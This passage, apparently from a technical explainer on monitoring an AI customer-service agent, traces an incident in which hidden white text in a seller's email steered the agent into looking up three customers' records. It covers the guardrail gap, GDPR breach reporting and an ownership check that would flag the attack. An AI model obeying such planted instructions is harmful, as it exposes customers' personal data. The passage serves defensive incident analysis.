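The database log shows the effect of the attack but not its cause, so the program passes the case to a security analyst, who has permission to open ticket 31877. The analyst finds the white text in the seller's email, which explains both the lookups and the extra tokens. The guardrail's record shows that policy version 7 let the text through, so the team knows which check to repair.

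The person on duty can now withdraw `get_account` while the analyst searches other tickets for the same text. The compliance officer has to decide whether the lookups were a personal data breach that the GDPR requires the retailer to report, generally within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. She can see which three customers were affected without reading the first customer's email.

In the wrong-order variation, no quality alarm goes off, so nobody would open the joined record. But a program could use the record to check on every run whether the order belongs to the customer who asked. This check would flag the attack, but it would also flag some harmless runs in which a customer asks about a present that someone else ordered for her.
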